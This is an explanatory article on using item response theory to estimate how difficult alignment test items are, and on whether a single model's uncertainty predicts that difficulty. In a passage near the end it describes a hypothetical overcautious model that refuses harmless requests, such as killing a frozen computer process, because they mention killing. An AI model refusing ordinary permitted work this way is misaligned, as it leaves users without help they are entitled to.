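# Estimating the difficulty of alignment test items and training examples with item response theory

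## What item difficulty means and how item response theory estimates it

Language models are programs that generate text, and aligning one means getting it to behave safely, honestly and as its developers intend. Much of this work uses items, which are individual test questions, prompts or training examples that each receive their own score. An item might be a maths problem, a request for help with a crime, or a question with a tempting false answer. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested 192 models on eight safety benchmarks (standard test sets) with 5,255 items in total, so a full run means about a million responses.

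Some responses are not worth collecting. An evaluator who wants to tell two cautious models apart learns nothing from a request that both are certain to refuse. A trainer may want to leave out examples that the model already handles or is still far from being able to handle. The evaluator and the trainer both need to know how hard each item is for a given model, because an item that is hard for a small model may be trivial for a large one.

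There are two broad ways to estimate an item's difficulty. One is to use a self-uncertainty proxy, which measures a single model's uncertainty, for instance by how much its answers vary when it is asked the same question several times. The other is to use the pattern of passes and failures across many models. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, takes the second approach. It estimates the difficulty of every item and the ability of every test-taker together.

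### The response matrix and the failure rate

The raw material for IRT is a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Each cell holds a 1 for a pass or a 0 for a failure. The simplest estimate of an item's difficulty is the share of zeros in its column. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, write this failure rate as

D(item) = (number of models in M that fail the item) / (number of models in M)

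where M is the reference population, the set of models whose answers define the difficulty. Change M and every number can change. The size of M also limits how finely the rate can grade items: Bao and colleagues used eight models, so an item's failure rate could take only nine values. They also keep this quantity apart from confidence, which belongs to one model and one response. A model can be sure of its answer to a problem that most other models get wrong.

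The failure rate is good enough for many purposes. It is less reliable when different models have answered different items, since an item that only weak models attempted will look harder than it is. It also doesn't reflect which models failed, so two items that half the models fail count as equally hard, even if the strong models pass one and a random-looking mixture passes the other.

### Four formulas

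IRT addresses these problems by assigning a probability to every cell of the matrix. Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960, and Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick set out the general framework in 1968. According to *Item Response Theory* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021), Allan Birnbaum's two- and three-parameter models appeared in the same period, and test designers still use them widely.

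All of these models place test-takers and items on a single line. A language model's position on the line is its ability, θ, and an item's position is its difficulty, b. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the distance between the two into a probability. It equals 0.5 at x = 0, about 0.73 at x = 1 and about 0.95 at x = 3. The four common versions are:

- 1PL, or Rasch: P = σ(θ − b)
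- 2PL: P = σ(a(θ − b))
- 3PL: P = c + (1 − c) σ(a(θ − b))
- 4PL: P = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

In the 1PL, a model's chance of passing an item depends only on its ability minus the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, the chance is 50%, and each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of passing by e, about 2.7.

The two-parameter logistic model (2PL) adds a discrimination parameter, a, which sets how sharply the chance of passing rises around the item's difficulty, b. An AI model whose ability is one unit above b has a 0.60 chance of passing if a = 0.4 and a 0.82 chance if a = 1.5. As a approaches infinity, the curve becomes a step, so a model is certain to fail if its ability is below b and certain to pass if it is above b.

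The 3PL adds a floor, c, to the chance of passing, to account for test-takers who pass without having what the item tests. With this floor, the chance of passing at θ = b is halfway between c and 1 instead of 0.5. On a question with four options, c should be near 0.25, the rate of blind guessing, which makes the chance of passing at θ = b about 0.625. Land and Bikel (2026) point out in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* that c can be lower than the guessing rate when one wrong option systematically attracts models.

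The 4PL adds a ceiling, d. *Bridging Item Response Theory and Factor Analysis* (2024) explains that in human testing, a ceiling below 1 allows for slips and inattention by people who know the answer. On a machine benchmark, a very low ceiling means that even the strongest models rarely give the reference answer, often because that answer is wrong.

More parameters always allow a closer fit, so the choice of model depends on how many parameters the data can support. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared all four versions on each of their eight benchmarks, with roughly 170 usable models per benchmark. A likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether extra parameters improve the fit by more than chance would, rejected the 1PL's equal slopes on every benchmark. Within each benchmark, the fitted discriminations varied by about a factor of ten. By the Akaike criterion, which adds a small penalty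 per parameter, the 3PL beat the 2PL only on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where lenient scoring of some items may act like a guessing floor. The 4PL was never the best of the four, and on several benchmarks the optimisation failed.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the 2PL, which seems reasonable, but the 1PL did better on the Bayesian criterion for seven of the eight benchmarks. They attribute this to the size of the criterion's penalty, which is about 5.1 per parameter at this sample size. They may be right, but the penalty is there for a reason, since 170 answers can show that slopes differ across a benchmark and still leave any single slope poorly determined.

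### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

The abilities and difficulties are both unknown beforehand, so the analyst has to estimate them from the matrix of passes and failures alone. The estimates are the values that maximize the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed passes and failures given those values.

Fitting the 1PL starts with rough guesses for the difficulties and abilities. *TopicResponse* (2016), a work on measuring students in online courses, starts each difficulty at log((1 − p)/p), where p is the proportion of test-takers who solved the item. An item that 80% solve starts at −1.39, and one that 20% solve starts at +1.39. Each ability gets a similar starting value from the test-taker's pass rate. A computer can then hold the abilities fixed and adjust each difficulty until the number of passes the formula predicts for the item matches the number observed.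 Next, it holds the difficulties fixed and adjusts each ability in the same way. Repeating these two steps until the values stop changing gives the joint maximum likelihood estimate.

Most modern work uses a variant of joint estimation called marginal maximum likelihood. In joint estimation, if a test has a fixed number of items, the difficulty estimates don't converge to the true values however many people take the test, because each new person adds another unknown ability. Marginal maximum likelihood avoids this by treating abilities as draws from a distribution, usually a normal one, and averaging over that distribution while estimating the item parameters. It then uses those parameters to estimate each test-taker's ability. Chen and colleagues show that the two approaches give similar results when there are many test-takers and many items.

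Both assume that a single ability is enough to describe a test-taker. They also assume local independence, meaning that among test-takers with the same θ, passing one item does not change the probability of passing another. Neither assumption is safe for language models. For example, a model that fails one paraphrase of a harmful request is probably more likely to fail another, for reasons that a general ability does not capture. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) tests the single-ability assumption on HarmBench by fitting item response models with one to ten abilities.

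Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. In the 2PL, doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination also leaves the predictions unchanged. The data therefore cannot determine where zero lies or how large a unit is, and the analyst has to choose. A common choice sets the mean ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Land and Bikel do this with a penalty term that pulls the abilities of their 114 models towards those values. A difficulty of 0.5 then means half a standard deviation above the average ability of these particular models. If the same items are fitted to a stronger set of models, their difficulties will drop, though the items have not changed.

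The choice of zero point hardly matters for a single fit, but it matters a great deal when comparing two, as *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (Zeileis, 2024) shows. Two groups of students at the University of Innsbruck sat versions of a 13-item mathematics exam back to back. Zeileis fitted the 1PL to each group and then had to line up the two scales. With the first item as the common zero point, nearly every other item appeared to differ in difficulty between the groups. With item 10 as the zero point, only three items differed much. The second result is far more believable because item 10 asked both groups to solve a system of three linear equations from the same template. Changing the zero point did not alter the item difficulties relative to one another within either group.

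A prior is a distribution, chosen before the fit, that gives more weight to plausible parameter values. It pulls estimates towards those values, strongly where data are thin and hardly at all where they are plentiful. A school exam may have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items, whereas a benchmark has thousands of items and perhaps a hundred or two hundred language models, so each item's parameters are estimated from few answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put a prior on each item's discrimination for this reason, and another on its intercept, which combines discrimination and difficulty. They checked the effect by splitting the language models into two halves and fitting each half separately. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of that discrimination in the other half without priors, and 68% with them.

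### A worked example: four models and two items

To illustrate what the formulas can and cannot detect, suppose four models have abilities of −1, 0, 1 and 2, estimated from other items and held fixed. The two strongest models pass item A, while the weakest and the strongest pass item B.

| Ability θ | Item A | Item B | 1PL chance of a pass if b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | fail | pass | 0.18 |
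| 0 | fail | fail | 0.38 |
| 1 | pass | fail | 0.62 |
| 2 | pass | pass | 0.82 |

Both items have a failure rate of one half. The 1PL estimate of b is the value at which the predicted passes add up to the observed passes. The last column sums to 2, and each item has two passes, so both items get b = 0.5. Different models passed the two items, but this does not affect the estimate.

The 2PL separates them, but the slope estimate for item A is infinite without a prior. Every model that failed A has lower ability than every model that passed it, and a steeper curve always fits a perfect split like this better. With b at 0.5, the likelihood of A's four results is 0.26 at a = 1, 0.48 at a = 2, 0.85 at a = 5 and 0.99 at a = 10, and it never peaks. As the slope grows, any difficulty between 0 and 1 fits about as well as any other. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe this behaviour as a reason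 for using priors.

The best slope for item B is zero. A flat curve at 0.5 gives B's results a likelihood of 1/16, or 0.063, compared with 0.035 for the 1PL curve. When a = 0, the formula gives σ(0) = 0.5 whatever b is, so the item has no difficulty, in the sense that no level of ability marks the change from failing to passing.

Four models are too few to tell whether B is a bad item, such as one with a wrong answer key or one that tests something other than what the rest of the test measures. If an item follows the 1PL perfectly and exactly two of these four models pass it, the chance that those two are the weakest and the strongest is about 8%. A benchmark with thousands of sound items would therefore contain many columns like B's by luck alone.

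### What the 1PL adds to a failure rate

When every model has answered every item, the 1PL ranks items in exactly the same order as their failure rates, which is why A and B tied. As in the example, fitting the model sets each item's b so that predicted passes equal observed passes. Predicted passes depend on the same set of abilities for every item and fall as b rises, so an item with fewer passes must have a higher b, and two items with equally many passes must have the same b. Someone who only wants the hardest hundred items in a complete matrix can therefore just count failures.

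The 1PL does space items differently than raw failure rates do. By the starting formula above, a rise in failure rate from 50% to 59% moves an item up by about 0.36 units, while a rise from 90% to 99% moves it up by about 2.4. This fits the intuition that the same rise means much more near 100% than near 50%. In the Innsbruck exam, most items had solution rates between 40% and 80%, but fewer than 15% of students solved one that asked for an integral. Zeileis found that the fitted difficulties followed the same pattern as the solution rates but placed the hardest and easiest items further from the rest.

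Item response theory also places models and items on the same scale, which a failure rate does not. A model at 1.2 has a 73% chance of passing an item at 0.2, and we can predict this chance even for pairs that nobody has tested.

The biggest practical gain comes when the data are incomplete. Suppose only the two weaker models from the example, at −1 and 0, answer item C, and only the two stronger ones, at 1 and 2, answer item D. One model passes each item. The failure rates are again equal, at one half, but the 1PL puts C at −0.5 and D at 1.5. A model at 0.5 would have a 73% chance of passing C and a 27% chance of passing D. This works only if the models' abilities are already on one scale, which requires the models to share enough items elsewhere in the matrix. If the weak and strong models had no items in common, directly or through other models, the data could not determine the difficulty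 of C relative to D.

On a complete matrix, then, only the richer formulas use the information about which models failed an item. The 2PL uses it to set slopes, and the 4PL uses it to spot items that strong models miss. A simple count of failures cannot reproduce this part of IRT, which also needs the most data.

### How much an item tells you

A difficulty estimate says where an item sits. It does not say how useful the item is for measuring a given model. For that, IRT uses Fisher information, which expresses how much one response to the item narrows the estimate of the model's ability. Under the 2PL it is

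I(θ) = a² P (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of passing. The product P(1 − P) is largest when P = 0.5, because the result is then most uncertain beforehand. So an item is most informative for a model whose ability equals its difficulty, where the information reaches a²/4. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) use this quantity in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* to choose each next item for a model from its answers so far, a procedure known as adaptive testing.

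Suppose an item has a = 1.5 and b = 0.5. For a model at θ = 0, the chance of a pass is 0.32 and the information is about 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.56. For a model at θ = 4, the chance of a pass is above 0.99 and the information is about 0.01. The item is the same in both cases, but the second model's ability is so far above the item's difficulty that a pass is nearly certain and adds little to the estimate of that ability.

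Information adds up across items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. With fifty items like this one, the standard error would be about 0.2 units for the model at θ = 0 and about 1.3 units for the model at θ = 4. The second figure is larger than the standard deviation of the reference population under the usual anchor. A benchmark is saturated when most models of interest are in that second position, with scores so close to the maximum that the test hardly separates them.

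An item that every model answers the same way carries no information about how the models differ. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such items, 8% of their collection, before fitting anything. Most were items that every generative model in the panel got right, and a large share were safety items. Items that no model in the reference population has passed are just as unhelpful. Hofmann and colleagues note that these all receive effectively the same maximum difficulty, so the fit cannot be used to grade a new, stronger model on them.

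An item can also be uninformative because its curve is flat. For example, an item with a = 0.4 and b = 0.5 gives information of about 0.04 at θ = 0, a twelfth of what the steeper item gives there, even though its difficulty is close to the model's ability. Its maximum information at any ability, a²/4, is also 0.04. A saturated item can still help measure weaker models, but a flat item is of little use for measuring any model. Saturation calls for harder items, while a flat item needs someone to read it and find out why strong and weak models do about equally well on it.

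Fisher information measures how precisely a response to an item lets us estimate a model's ability. An item can be excellent for that and still teach the model nothing, so none of this measures an item's value for training.

### Scoring safe behaviour as a pass

The formulas need a 1 or a 0 in every cell. The choice is obvious for a maths problem, but for an alignment item, which tests for safe, honest or intended behaviour, someone must decide which response counts as a pass. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues enter a 1 when a model gives the response that the benchmark's designers wanted. For a harmful request, that is generally a refusal. For OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look dangerous, it is an answer. For TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common falsehoods, it is a truthful answer. Each cell records how a string match, a classifier or another language model labelled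 the response.

This coding changes what the parameters mean but not the mathematics. On a set of harmful requests, θ is a model's tendency to refuse, and b is the value of θ at which a model has an even chance of refusing the item. A "difficult" item is a request that even fairly cautious models go along with, perhaps because it sounds innocent, and it need not be intellectually demanding. A model with high "ability" need not be intelligent either, since a simple program that refused every request would be at the top of the scale.

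The direction of the scale is also a convention. Since 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), an analyst who swapped all the passes and failures would get the same 2PL fit with the signs of θ and b reversed, and the scale would then measure compliance. The response matrix contains no information about whether refusing is good. The program that refuses everything ranks highest on harmful requests and lowest on OR-Bench-Hard, and neither rank alone measures its safety.

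*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard formulas are a poor fit for propensities, which are tendencies to behave in a certain way. In the 2PL with a positive slope, a higher θ always means a better chance of a pass. This suits arithmetic, because more skill never hurts on an arithmetic problem, but a tendency can be too strong as well as too weak. The paper's example is a choice between a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A reckless model chooses badly, and so does one too risk-averse to take the even chance.

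They replace the single difficulty with a lower and an upper limit, and multiply two logistic curves:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b_low)) · σ(a(b_high − θ))

A is a constant that scales the curve so that its peak is 1. The chance of a pass is high in the band between the limits and falls on both sides. If the upper limit goes to infinity, so that no amount of the tendency is too much, the formula reduces to the 2PL. Locating a model means finding the θ that best explains which bands it falls inside. The follow-up work *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) builds its item sets on that principle.

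The ordinary 2PL is still defensible for a benchmark made up entirely of harmful requests, because extra caution never lowers the score on those items. The band matters when items on one scale require opposite behavior to pass, as they would if someone pooled harmful and harmless requests and fitted a single θ.

Skill can also be confused with tendency. A model that fails a TruthfulQA item may be repeating a popular myth, or it may not know the truth, and it scores 0 either way. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried to separate the two by writing items so easy that a wrong choice would reflect the model's tendencies rather than a lack of skill. The benchmarks that most safety evaluators use were not designed this way, so their fitted "abilities" may reflect both.

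## Can one model's uncertainty reveal how hard a problem is?

Fitting an item response model requires answers from many models, which a new set of items doesn't have. But a single model is usually available, and if it is more uncertain on hard items than on easy ones, its uncertainty might give a usable estimate of difficulty before any other model has answered them. In November 2026, Bao and colleagues tested this by measuring the uncertainty of one model at a time, the "focal" model, and comparing it with the failure rate among other models.

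### How to measure uncertainty

Rewording disagreement starts with seven versions of a problem that all keep its meaning. On HARP, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, one version rephrases the question and another reorders the premises. The rest change the notation, turn the text into an outline or a dialogue, put the options in a table, or translate everything into Chinese. The focal model answers all seven. Seven answers make 21 pairs, and perturbation consistency (PC) is the share of pairs that match:

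PC = (pairs with the same valid answer) / 21

The signal is 1 − PC, which is 0 when all seven answers agree and 1 when no two do.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave seven responses to a HARP problem about a complex number. Two answered E, three answered A, and two contained no readable answer. Seven responses form 21 pairs. The two Es make one matching pair and the three As make three, while responses without a readable answer match nothing, including each other. PC is therefore 4/21, or about 0.19, and the disagreement is 17/21, or about 0.81. The correct answer was E, which Qwen3-8B had given to the original wording. But six of the eight models in the reference population failed the problem, so here the disagreement was a better guide to difficulty than the correct answer.

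Semantic entropy leaves the wording alone. The focal model answers the original question seven more times, with some randomness in its sampling, and a further call to a language model groups the answers that mean the same thing. If group c holds n_c of the N valid answers, then

semantic entropy = −Σ (n_c/N) log(n_c/N)

Seven answers in one group give 0. A split of four and three gives 0.68, and seven different answers give the maximum, 1.95.

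Token entropy looks inside a single response. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each position t it assigns a probability p_tj to each candidate j for the next token. Bao and colleagues requested the twenty likeliest candidates, rescaled their probabilities to sum to 1, and averaged the entropy over all T positions:

token entropy = (1/T) Σ_t [−Σ_j p_tj log p_tj]

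They also tried two simpler versions. Least confidence is 1 minus the average probability of the top candidate, and margin uncertainty is 1 minus the average gap between the probabilities of the top two candidates.

One can also ask the focal model directly. For stated confidence, the model gives its chance of answering correctly as a number q from 0 to 100, and the signal is 1 − q/100. A verbal version offers five labels from "very sure" to "very unsure", coded 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. For self-rated difficulty, the model rates the problem from 1 (trivial) to 5 (olympiad level) for "a strong AI model", and the rating is the signal. A final signal, solution length, is the number of tokens in the response. It isn't really a measure of confidence, since a model may write at length because it is thorough or just wordy.

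### How well the signals track other models' failures

The main experiment used 500 items from HARP and 500 from E2H-AMC, a collection of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. The eight reference models were open, had 8 to 70 billion parameters, and were much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. For each focal model, the target was the failure rate among the other seven. Including the focal model would have counted its own mistakes towards the difficulty that its uncertainty was supposed to predict.

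The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. The figures below are averages over focal models.

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording disagreement | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 |
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.489 |
| Self-rated difficulty | 0.466 | 0.390 |
| Stated confidence, as a number | 0.386 | 0.293 |
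| Stated confidence, in words | 0.291 | 0.338 |
| Token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 |

Token entropy probably predicts difficulty poorly because it averages over the whole response. Most tokens in a worked solution are wording and formatting, and a model can give "thus" and "so" similar probabilities while giving one answer a probability near 1.

The order of the top three is much less certain. The averages for disagreement and semantic entropy cover four focal models per dataset, while those for length and token entropy cover all eight. When Bao and colleagues instead measured length on the reworded problems with the same four models, it scored 0.623 on HARP, well ahead of disagreement, but only 0.484 on E2H-AMC.

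Disagreement and length carry some information about a problem's difficulty beyond whether the focal model solves it. Models tend to fail on the same problems, so a signal that only detected when the focal model was about to fail would still correlate with other models' failures. Bao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on just the items that the focal model had answered correctly. Disagreement still correlated with other models' failures at 0.423 on HARP and 0.550 on E2H-AMC, and length at 0.481 and 0.588. The correlation for token entropy fell to about 0.14.

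The pooled correlations were much weaker on the items the focal model got wrong, at 0.179 for disagreement, 0.138 for semantic entropy and 0.211 for length. Once a model has failed an item, its uncertainty is a poor guide to whether the item is hard for everyone or only for that model. This seriously limits the use of a weak model to grade difficult items.

In one published example, Qwen3-8B answered a simple square root problem wrongly but gave the same correct answer to all seven rewordings. The item's failure rate was one in eight, which means that every other reference model solved it. The model's consistent answers to the rewordings therefore correctly indicated an easy item, although the example looks at first like a confident mistake.

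The association also holds outside maths, though it is weaker. Bao and colleagues tested three focal models on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ProofWriter (logical deduction) and SQuAD (reading comprehension). Disagreement correlated positively with difficulty in all nine combinations, with correlations between 0.24 and 0.48. The correlation for token entropy changed sign in several of the ProofWriter and SQuAD combinations. The difficulty measure was probably coarse here. If it came from the same three models with the focal one left out, it could take only the values 0, 0.5 and 1.

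### What length and self-ratings respond to

Response length is an attractive measure of difficulty because it performs well and needs only one response. However, *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) gives a reason for caution. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, on E2H-AMC, whose problems already had difficulty estimates from item response theory, based on school students' results. The model wrote more on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably. The link between response length and difficulty for students grew stronger as reasoning effort increased.

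Length may therefore track how hard a problem is for people and only indirectly how hard it is for models. Bao and colleagues found that the two are related but far from identical, as their models' failure rates correlated with human-derived difficulty at 0.535 on E2H-AMC and 0.354 on HARP. Human difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because length did better on HARP, where humans and models agreed less.

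*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's difficulty ratings only weakly predicted which items it got wrong. The study had 21 models rate medical, English and SAT exam items and also answer them. On average, the chance that a failed item had a higher rating than a passed one was 0.56, compared with 0.5 for random ratings. The best model, GPT-5, reached 0.67. The models' ratings also agreed more with each other than with the difficulty that students experienced.

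This is compatible with the 0.39 to 0.47 for self-ratings on the maths problems. A model can recognise the features that usually make a problem hard without being able to tell which problems it will get wrong. The prompts also differed, since Li and colleagues showed the models the correct answer and asked about exam-takers.

### Small gains from routing

If uncertainty tracks difficulty, it should help decide which items to send to a stronger, more expensive model. Bao and colleagues tried this with Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-14B as the weak models and GPT-5.5 as the strong one. They didn't send the most uncertain items, because the strong model may fail on those too. In a preliminary check on E2H-AMC, GPT-5.4 beat two small models by 33 percentage points in the hardest band and by 46 in the next hardest, but did 6 points worse in the easiest.

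Some of that pattern may result from how the difficulty bands were defined. On both datasets checked, the small models' average accuracy was exactly 0 in the hardest band and exactly 1 in the easiest, which suggests that the bands partly reflect those models' own results. The pattern still motivated a rule that sends an item onwards only if its consistency falls between two thresholds.

On 280 test items per weak model, the rule beat the best alternative at each budget by 0.29 to 4.36 percentage points. Three of the four gains were below one point, or one to two items. The largest, about twelve items, came from Phi-4 with a target of sending on 20% of items, where the best alternative was choosing items at random.

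A second application used token probabilities and length to choose between reasoning methods for the same model. With Qwen3-8B, this approach scored 85.6% and used about 50% more tokens than ordinary step-by-step reasoning, which scored 85.8%. A correlation of 0.5 is evidently too weak to guide many good decisions about individual items.

### How much noise in the target hides

The failure rate of seven models is a rough measurement, which lowers every correlation in the table. Bao and colleagues checked its stability by splitting the eight reference models into two groups of four and ranking the items by each group's failures. The two rankings correlated at 0.849 on E2H-AMC but only 0.519 on HARP. Both figures are higher than the medians across all 35 possible splits, which were 0.818 and 0.463.

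HARP's multiple-choice format may be part of the reason, because lucky guesses add noise to a failure rate. Whatever the cause, two standard formulas from test theory give an idea of how much the noise matters. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a longer test from the correlation r between two shorter ones. Here the "test" of an item is the panel of models, and going from four models to seven multiplies its length by k = 7/4:

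reliability = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

With HARP's median of 0.463, this gives 0.810/1.347, or about 0.60. The attenuation formula then estimates what the correlation would be without noise in the target:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √reliability

The failure rate of seven models has a reliability of 0.60, so even a perfect measure of how hard these items are for models of this kind would correlate with it at only about 0.78, the square root of 0.60. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.532 by 0.78 gives a corrected correlation of about 0.69. The correction is small for E2H-AMC, where the reliability is about 0.89 and its square root is 0.94.

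| Signal | HARP, observed | HARP, corrected (approx.) | E2H-AMC, observed | E2H-AMC, corrected (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording disagreement | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Solution length | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Token entropy | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

These corrected figures are approximate. Using the 0.519 and 0.849 from the main split instead of the medians gives 0.66 and 0.58 for disagreement. The split with the lowest agreement on HARP would give 0.75. The formulas assume that the two halves are interchangeable and that their errors are independent. Eight models with different sizes and overlapping training data don't meet these assumptions. The formulas were also made for ordinary correlations, but these are rank correlations with many ties, because a failure rate out of seven can take only eight values.

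The correction doesn't adjust for noise in the signals, because that noise is present whenever someone uses them. It suggests that the proxies work better on HARP than the raw correlations imply, and that token entropy really is a weak proxy. Even at a correlation of 0.69, disagreement would account for just under half of the variation in the difficulty ranking.

### From failure rates to fitted difficulty

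None of this compares uncertainty with a difficulty estimated by item response theory. Difficulties from the 1PL would give the same Spearman correlation as failure rates, because the two rank items identically on a complete matrix like this one and Spearman's correlation depends only on order.

The 2PL could rank items differently from the failure rate. In *RIDE* (2025), 37.14% of models answered each of two maths questions correctly, but the questions' fitted difficulties differed (0.599 and 0.778) because four high-ability models solved the first and not the second. Bao and colleagues' data cover only eight models, far too few to estimate 2PL slopes for a thousand items, so we can't tell from them whether uncertainty would follow the 2PL's order or the failure rate's.

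In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) come closest to testing this directly. They trained linear probes (simple regressions on a model's internal activations) to predict a problem's fitted difficulty before the model starts its answer. The best probe reached a rank correlation of 0.58 on grade-school maths problems whose difficulties came from other language models' responses. On E2H-AMC, whose difficulties came from students, the best probe reached 0.88.

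The probes' 0.58 is close to what rewording disagreement achieved, but the probes were trained on hundreds of items whose difficulty was already known, and 0.58 is the best result from a search over many models, layers and token positions. A signal like disagreement needs no difficulty labels. In both cases, information from one model predicted difficulty for other models only moderately well.

No study seems to have compared ordinary uncertainty signals with 2PL difficulties from a large panel of models, although this would need little beyond existing response data and one more model. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, fitted the 1PL to the answers of thousands of models, but compared the resulting difficulties with item features, such as the length of the question or reference answer, and found mostly weak correlations. Li and colleagues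 fitted the 1PL to their 21 models, but compared the difficulties with students' results rather than the models' own ratings. *Are You Doubtful?* (2024) found model uncertainty useful for predicting how difficult exam items are for people.

Much higher correlations have been reported for averages over groups of questions, which are easier to predict than the difficulty of individual questions. In *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) had a model list up to twenty wrong answers to a question and rate how plausible each one was. If many are about equally plausible, the entropy of the ratings is high and the question counts as hard. They grouped questions by how many of ten models answered them correctly, then correlated that number with each group's average entropy. The correlations were between −0.88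 and −0.96 on three datasets and −0.62 on a fourth. There are at most eleven such groups, and averaging removes most of the scatter between individual questions, so a modest relationship for individual questions can look nearly perfect. On the same test, a more conventional uncertainty measure did worse, with correlations of −0.45 to −0.56.

### Confidence without a right answer

All of these tests used items with a reference answer. Alignment items often concern values or judgement, and a model can be confident about them for reasons unrelated to how easy they are. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that shows this problem in elicitation methods, which try to get a model to sort true claims from false ones without human labels for the task. Some methods compare the probabilities of a positive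 and a negative answer, and others use linear probes, but all of them give each claim a truth score.

They mixed correct and incorrect solutions to school arithmetic problems with contested political claims, for example that the right to bear arms is fundamental to personal liberty. A good method would give very high or very low scores to the arithmetic and middling scores to the political claims. Instead, the methods were often at least as confident about the political claims as about the arithmetic.

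The full paper, *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, measures this with a ratio. If G stands for the scores on arithmetic and P for the scores on politics, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(mean of G − mean of P)²]

The ratio is 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and it approaches 1 when the political scores cluster around the arithmetic average. If the two averages are equal, a ratio of 0.6 means the political scores vary two-thirds as much as the arithmetic ones. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 0.6, though some separated right from wrong arithmetic well.

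A low ratio can have more than one cause. One probe method had mostly learned to tell maths from politics, which pushes the averages apart and lowers the ratio without any overconfidence. Overconfidence is clearer in a prompting method that reused the model's own earlier labels as examples. It came to classify all politically liberal answers as correct, giving decisive scores to claims that have no correct label.

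Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing arithmetic with politics is unrealistic. They also used a version of Llama 3.1 70B that hadn't been trained to act as an assistant, and they didn't let it reason before answering. The spread of truth scores also wasn't one of the signals in the maths experiments. Their result is therefore evidence that a model's confidence can fail to match how easy a value-laden item is, but it doesn't show how often disagreement across rewordings or semantic entropy would mislead. The closest Bao and colleagues came to alignment items was 100 MMLU questions on moral scenarios, which they pooled with five other subjects.

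These signals will probably mislead in some cases, though, because rewording disagreement and semantic entropy measure how stable a model's answers are, and a firm habit makes answers stable whether or not they are right. Suppose training has taught a model to refuse anything that mentions killing. It will refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, however the user phrases the request. Disagreement and semantic entropy will be near zero, and the refusals will be short, so the item looks easy by all three measures. But if the item tests for needless refusals, the model will fail it every time.

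A shared error has the same effect. If many models learned the same popular myth from similar text, each will repeat it consistently under all seven rewordings. A failure rate would show that the item is hard, provided the answer key is right. A contested political claim has no answer key, so neither a failure rate nor an item response model can assign it a difficulty unless someone first supplies a key.

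When an item has only two outcomes, disagreement among a model's answers also can't show whether the model usually passes or usually fails. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability P each time, independently across rewordings. Two of its answers then differ with probability 2P(1 − P), which is also the expected disagreement. A model that refuses 95% of the time and one that refuses 5% of the time both have an expected disagreement of 0.095, although one nearly always passes and the other nearly always fails.

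On hard maths problems, a model's answers tend to scatter over many wrong values, so disagreement among them can keep rising as the problems get harder. When an alignment item has only two outcomes, such as refusing or complying, disagreement rises until the item's difficulty matches the model's ability, then falls. Disagreement can therefore show how close the item's difficulty is to the model's ability. It can't show which is greater, but the refusal rate can.

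### What one model can and cannot supply

The main advantage of a proxy is that it works on new items without other models. Solution length and token entropy can be measured from a single response, and a self-rating takes one short extra call. Stronger signals need more calls. Rewording disagreement takes seven rewritten problems, seven checks that the meaning survived and seven answers, or about 21 calls per item. Asking eight different models once each takes eight calls and produces a column of a response matrix. Rewording disagreement therefore saves money only if the other models are expensive or unavailable, or if the rewordings already exist from earlier work.

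A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 may well be good enough for choosing which items to look at first. But one model's uncertainty can't replace item calibration, because it gives only one number per item, which is not enough to estimate discrimination. In the earlier worked example, only the weakest and strongest models passed item B, yet any single model's uncertainty about it might look ordinary.

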